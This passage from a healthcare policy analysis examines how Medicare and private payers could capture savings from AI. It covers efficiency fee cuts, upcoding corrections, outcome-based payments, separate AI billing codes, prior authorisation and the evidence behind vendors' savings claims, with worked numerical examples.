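Without the adjustment, the procedure would have paid $133.60 in 2026 at the same conversion factor, so the adjustment cut the payment by $1.67, or 1.25%. The payment still rose that year because Congress had temporarily added 2.5% to all fees. In 2027 the conversion factor falls by 2.31%, more than CMS had proposed in July (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027*). Most of that fall comes from the end of the temporary increase, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), so it does not return savings from AI to taxpayers.

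The efficiency adjustment doesn't lower Medicare's total spending either. CMS has to keep overall spending on doctors roughly the same when it changes RVUs, so it raises the conversion factor to offset the cuts. The efficiency adjustment and other RVU changes together raised it by 0.49% in 2026, which adds about 65 cents to a 4-RVU office visit. The adjustment shifts money from surgeons and radiologists to family doctors and psychiatrists.

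A private insurer could save more. If it uses Medicare's RVUs but pays its own fixed price of $33 per unit, its payment for the procedure falls from $132 to $130.35. Doctors would then have to negotiate a higher price to get the money back.

Supporters see the adjustment as overdue. According to Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026*, CMS points out that Medicare's independent advisers, government auditors and researchers of different political views have long found that Medicare overpays for some procedures and underpays for primary care. Radiology Business' *Congressmen introduce bill to delay controversial physician pay ‘efficiency’ adjustment* (2026) reports that CMS also expects AI to make radiologists and other doctors faster. When CMS proposed the cut, it asked for comments on whether AI would add to efficiency, according to a summary by the American College of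 Radiology (ACR).

Doctors object that much of their work has not become faster. Two congressmen who introduced a bill to delay the adjustment until at least 2030 cite research in which 90% of procedures took at least as long in 2023 as in 2019. *Doing more for less*, a study of hernia surgery, also found that operating times were stable while the operations became more complex. This is good evidence against applying the same cut to every service, but it covers surgery, where AI has so far replaced little of the doctor's work. A 2.5% cut would be far too small for reading mammograms, where AI saved 44% of the work in the Swedish trial, and too large for an operation that has not become faster.

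The cardiologists add that Medicare treats hospitals more generously than doctors. For 2026, CMS proposed raising hospital payments by 3.2% for inflation, then subtracting 0.8% for productivity. Doctors get the productivity cut without a regular increase for inflation. The cardiologists also warn that endless cuts would eventually reduce the value of most services to almost nothing. Ten cuts of 2.5% over 27 years add up to 22%, so that would take a very long time, but even a 22% cut would be unfair to a surgeon whose operation had not changed.

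The exemption for office visits covers the work with the best evidence of AI savings. But cutting the fee for those visits would be hard to defend while AI scribes save only minutes a day and many doctors don't have them.

It would be fairer to measure how long each service takes and reprice it accordingly. Hospital records already show when many operations start and end, and CMS has said it prefers large sets of recorded data to surveys. But past attempts to reprice individual services were slow. Congress set targets for savings from overvalued services between 2016 and 2018, and CMS missed them every year, according to *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels*. The penalty fell on all doctors, who lost about $2 billion.

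For 2027, Medicare will also pay 20% less for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, according to a CMS press release. If the visit costs $92 and the procedure $132, the total falls from $224 to about $206. CMS had proposed a 50% cut. A similar rule could reduce a fee where AI has been shown to do part of the work.

Fee cuts that exceed the real savings could harm patients. Doctors generally cannot charge Medicare patients more to make up the difference, so some may stop treating them (Blake, 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*). Others may sell their practices to hospitals. According to the AMA, Medicare's advisers have warned that such sales could increase spending.

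### Correcting for fuller coding

If AI leads clinics to bill for more complexity without providing more care, payers can lower the price of each code to compensate. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) workshop produced several options. Hospitals and clinics could be required to disclose when AI helped choose a code. Regulators could audit bills or set targets for cost growth. Payers could lower the price of level 4 and 5 visits at practices where those levels suddenly become more common, and the price of diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) in which coding has intensified.

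If clinics marked each claim that AI had helped to code, researchers could compare the clinics' bills from before and after they adopted it. But a simple yes or no would soon be of little use, since every large health system in one survey cited by PHTI had adopted AI for clinical documentation. It would be more useful to record which product a clinic uses, what the product does and when the clinic switched it on.

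To test whether the codes are right, *Policy brief* suggests that auditors compare a random sample of visit recordings with the signed notes. If a note lists a decision about blood pressure tablets, the auditor can hear whether the doctor and patient discussed them. Clinics would have to keep the recordings, which some patients may not want. *Policy brief* also recommends turning off features that let doctors accept suggested text automatically, and making insurers publish the criteria they use to lower codes.

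Repricing would affect spending most directly. Suppose a clinic billed 50 of every 100 visits at level 4 before it bought an AI scribe and 60 afterwards, with the rest at level 3. Lowering its level 4 price from $132 to $125.40 would return its income to what it was before the scribe. A neighbouring clinic without a scribe would lose nothing, which makes this fairer than an across-the-board cut.

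The rule could penalize a clinic whose patients really have become sicker. If a nearby practice closed and its most complex patients moved to this clinic, the rule would cut the clinic's prices just as its work became harder. A clinic could also avoid the cut by raising its levels gradually, and one that was already overbilling would keep its advantage. Payers could reduce these errors by checking patients' health using information the clinic does not control, such as hospital stays elsewhere.

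Medicare Advantage offers a precedent. Private plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do for similar patients, so federal law requires CMS to reduce the plans' risk scores by at least 5.9%. With a 5.9% reduction, a plan receives $941 a month instead of $1,000 for a member of average health, and about $1,129 instead of $1,200 for a sicker one.

The correction takes effect immediately and doesn't require anyone to review medical charts, but it is the same for every plan. If two plans have equally healthy members and one records 20% more illness, that plan still receives $188 a month more per member, and the other plan's payment is cut for extra coding it didn't do. The correction has also been too small to prevent the overpayments that Medicare's advisers attribute partly to upcoding.

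*Policy brief* predicts that CMS will probably make larger corrections if AI speeds up the recording of diagnoses. A correction based on each plan's own coding would be fairer to plans that code carefully, but CMS would need a reliable measure of how ill each plan's members really are.

### Paying for results

Payers could also pay a clinic a fixed amount for looking after a patient and make part of it depend on the patient's health. If AI lets the clinic do the work with fewer staff, the clinic keeps the saving at first, and the payer can lower the amount over time.

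Medicare's ACCESS model tests the first part of this idea. CMS announced the voluntary ten-year programme in December 2025, with a planned start in July 2026. It pays organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term joint and back pain, and depression. They receive a recurring payment for each patient instead of a fee for every call or device reading, and they earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach health targets, such as lower blood pressure.

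ACCESS therefore gives a company a reason to automate routine contact but not to add more of it. Medicare saves only if the payments are lower than the cost of the care they replace or prevent. If patients keep all their usual appointments and would have improved anyway, the programme adds to spending. It is too new for anyone to know which will happen.

Chris Altchek and Adam Boehler propose a stricter deal in a Fortune commentary (Altchek, 2026, *We run AI care companies. Medicare should cut our prices*). Medicare would publish a five-year schedule of payments for AI-enabled care. The price would fall every year, and 20% of it would depend on patients' outcomes. Providers would choose their mix of AI and staff, and would keep the difference if they cut their costs faster than the price fell. Altchek and Boehler want CMS to start with heart failure and then invite states and private insurers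 to use the same terms.

Both men would benefit from such contracts. Altchek founded and runs Cadence, and Boehler is managing partner of the healthcare investment firm Rubicon Founders. They acknowledge that the price cuts would apply to companies like theirs, but a guaranteed five-year contract would still be valuable to those companies, especially if the starting price were high.

They do not suggest how fast the price should fall. In the illustrative table below, Medicare pays $100 per patient a month in the first year and lowers the price by 5% a year. The company's costs start at $90 and fall by 10% a year.

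| Year | Full price | Price if the company misses every target | Company's cost | Profit if it meets the targets | Profit if it misses them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $80.00 | $90.00 | $10.00 | –$10.00 |
| 2 | $95.00 | $76.00 | $81.00 | $14.00 | –$5.00 |
| 3 | $90.25 | $72.20 | $72.90 | $17.35 | –$0.70 |
| 4 | $85.74 | $68.59 | $65.61 | $20.13 | $2.98 |
| 5 | $81.45 | $65.16 | $59.05 | $22.40 | $6.11 |

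By the fifth year, Medicare pays about 19% less than at the start, and the company's profit has more than doubled. But from the fourth year, the company makes money even if it misses every target, so the outcome payment protects patients less as AI gets cheaper. Medicare could increase the share of payment that depends on outcomes over time, or end contracts with companies that keep missing their targets.

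The main danger of any fixed payment is that a company earns more by doing less. It could sign up people with mild heart failure, discourage those who need frequent calls from a nurse, or let software handle a patient who should see a doctor. To prevent this, Altchek and Boehler propose higher payments for more complex patients and would have Medicare compare each company's results with those of others treating similarly complex patients. Clinicians would remain accountable for treatment decisions, and independent assessors would check the safety of new AI in supervised trials.

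These safeguards would help, but paying more for complex patients brings back the coding problem. A company could use AI to make its patients look sicker on paper, which would raise its fee and make its results look better. Medicare could limit this by measuring patients' complexity before they join the programme, and by calculating results for everyone who joined, including those who later left.

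Medicare already has some experience of paying for results. In accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals receive a bonus if total spending on their patients stays below a target. Three-quarters of the 476 groups in Medicare's main programme earned bonuses totalling $4.1 billion in 2024, and CMS calculates that Medicare saved a further $2.5 billion. CMS measures those savings against projected spending, so the estimate depends on how accurate the projections were.

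In 2027, Medicare will begin a mandatory payment test for specialists who treat heart failure or low back pain. From 2029, it will raise or lower their fees by up to 9%, based on how they performed two years earlier compared with other participants, according to AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). The maximum will grow to 12% by 2033. A cardiologist who uses AI to keep patients healthier could earn higher fees, but the test does not lower base fees as technology improves.

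### Separate payments for AI tools

Vendors often prefer a separate billing code for their software. A hospital that uses the software enters the code on the claim, and the payer pays an extra fee. AI that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage has had such a code since 2021.

CMS now groups many of these products under the name "Software as a Medical Service". For 2027, it proposed moving ten codes for software that analyses laboratory results out of the laboratory fee schedule and into the physician fee schedule. The regional contractors that process Medicare claims would set the prices, according to the AMA summary. In its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS also asked how it should account for technology when it pays for primary care.

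A separate fee for AI lowers spending only if another payment falls by more. Suppose a radiologist receives $50 to read a scan, $40 of it for their work, and AI costing $10 per scan cuts that work by 40%. If the payer adds the $10 and leaves the radiologist's fee alone, it pays $60 per scan. If it also cuts the $40 payment by 40%, or $16, it pays $44. A payer could refuse to create a new billing code for AI until it had reviewed the radiologist's fee.

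Even then, a fee for each use rewards using the software more often. A hospital that earns $3 on every AI analysis has a reason to run it on scans where it adds nothing. Payers can limit the billing code to patients who are likely to benefit, but checking who qualifies takes more paperwork.

The best argument for separate payment is that some useful tools would otherwise have no buyer. Software that catches missed fractures helps patients but may bring the hospital no extra income. *Policy brief* points out that without a direct payment, providers may also rely on higher coding to cover the cost of AI. A modest, temporary fee could be cheaper for payers than a permanent rise in visit levels if providers stopped raising those levels, but a separate code doesn't require them to stop.

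Medicare can be slow to lower the price it has set for a technology. It began paying for remote monitoring of patients' vital signs in 2019. CMS now believes that the devices may cost less than it first estimated, and it proposed lower payments for 2027. But the law generally limits cuts in the payment for an existing code to 19% a year. If a $100 service should cost $50, its price can fall only to $81 in the first year and doesn't reach $50 until the fourth. CMS considered replacing the old codes with new ones, which would avoid the limit. It could also give new AI codes an expiry date from the start, so that a high introductory price would not last after the software became cheap.

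### Less paperwork to automate

Administrative complexity wastes an estimated $266 billion a year in the United States, according to PHTI. Shared rules could make much of the administrative work unnecessary. If all insurers used the same criteria for approving a back scan, a clinic would need to learn only one set, and simple software could check most requests.

Participants in PHTI's workshop supported having insurers publish their medical policies in a form that software can read, and explain what a doctor should do next instead of simply refusing a request. They also supported requiring electronic record companies to build the approval process into their products. These changes would reduce missing forms and repeated questions, but they would not settle disagreements about which patients need treatment. Insurers would have to agree on common medical criteria to settle those, and each now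 uses its own criteria partly to control costs. Common criteria could harm patients if insurers all chose the strictest version.

A bolder option is to let doctors skip approval in return for a lower price. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for a $1,000 scan and spends $45 reviewing each one. If it drops the reviews and pays $975 per scan, it saves $45,000 on reviews and $25,000 on prices. It saves money overall unless the reviews would have prevented at least 7% of the scans. The clinic loses $25 per scan but saves about the same amount in paperwork, and patients no longer wait for approval. This option would suit services that insurers nearly always approve, but it would work badly for expensive treatments that doctors often overuse, because a small discount would not discourage overuse.

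Setting the same price for level 3 and level 4 visits could also simplify billing. A longer note could then no longer raise the bill by moving a visit from level 3 to level 4. With half of the visits at each level, a single price of $112.20 would cost the insurer the same as today's prices of $92.40 and $132.

However, clinics with sicker patients would lose money. A clinic with 80 of every 100 visits at level 4 would receive $11,220 per 100 visits instead of $12,408, a cut of almost 10%. It might shorten visits or avoid complex patients. In 2018, CMS proposed a single rate for most visit levels but never put it into effect. A version that paid more for patients with serious illnesses would be fairer, although clinics would again gain from recording more of those illnesses.

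AEI wants Medicare and employers to reward patients who choose cheaper care, so that providers who use AI to cut costs attract more patients. This could work for planned scans and operations, but a patient having a heart attack cannot compare prices.

### What proof should a savings assertion carry?

Payers cannot set fair prices without knowing how much AI actually saves. Suppose a vendor announces that a hospital's administrative costs fell by $10 million after it installed the vendor's software. Payers could ask five questions to judge how much that figure means. The answers below are illustrative.

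| Question | Answer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at similar hospitals without the software? | Their costs fell by $4 million | The software saved $6 million |
| What did the software, training and checking cost? | $3.5 million | The net saving is $2.5 million |
| Did total spending on patients change? | Insurers paid $4 million more because of fuller coding | Payers are worse off |
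| Did patients' health change? | Readmissions and deaths stayed the same | There is no health benefit to justify the extra spending |
| Who kept the money? | The hospital gained $6.5 million | None of the saving reached premiums |

The vendor's $10 million figure could be accurate and still mislead an employer who hoped for cheaper insurance. A good evaluation would follow patients for at least a year, because a tool can increase spending on tests at first and prevent hospital stays later. Anyone publishing a result should also disclose who paid for the study.

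Existing law covers part of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they publish them, and it says AI products are not exempt. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text.

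Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals about the product's safety. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures, or to have an independent auditor assess the product. It also agreed to tell customers about known risks. The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

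Both cases were about accuracy, but the same principle applies to a vendor that advertises a specific saving without evidence. The principle is harder to apply to a consultancy's forecast that AI "could" save billions, which is closer to an opinion. The law also allows a vendor to advertise truthfully that its software increases a hospital's revenue, even if insurers and patients pay for the increase.

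Buyers can ask for stronger proof than the law requires. Pearson recommends contracts that pay vendors according to measurable clinical outcomes. An employer could go further and withhold part of the fee until an independent analyst had compared the employer's total health spending per worker with that of similar employers. The employer would keep the withheld fee if the software hadn't saved it money, even if the vendor's other customers had saved.
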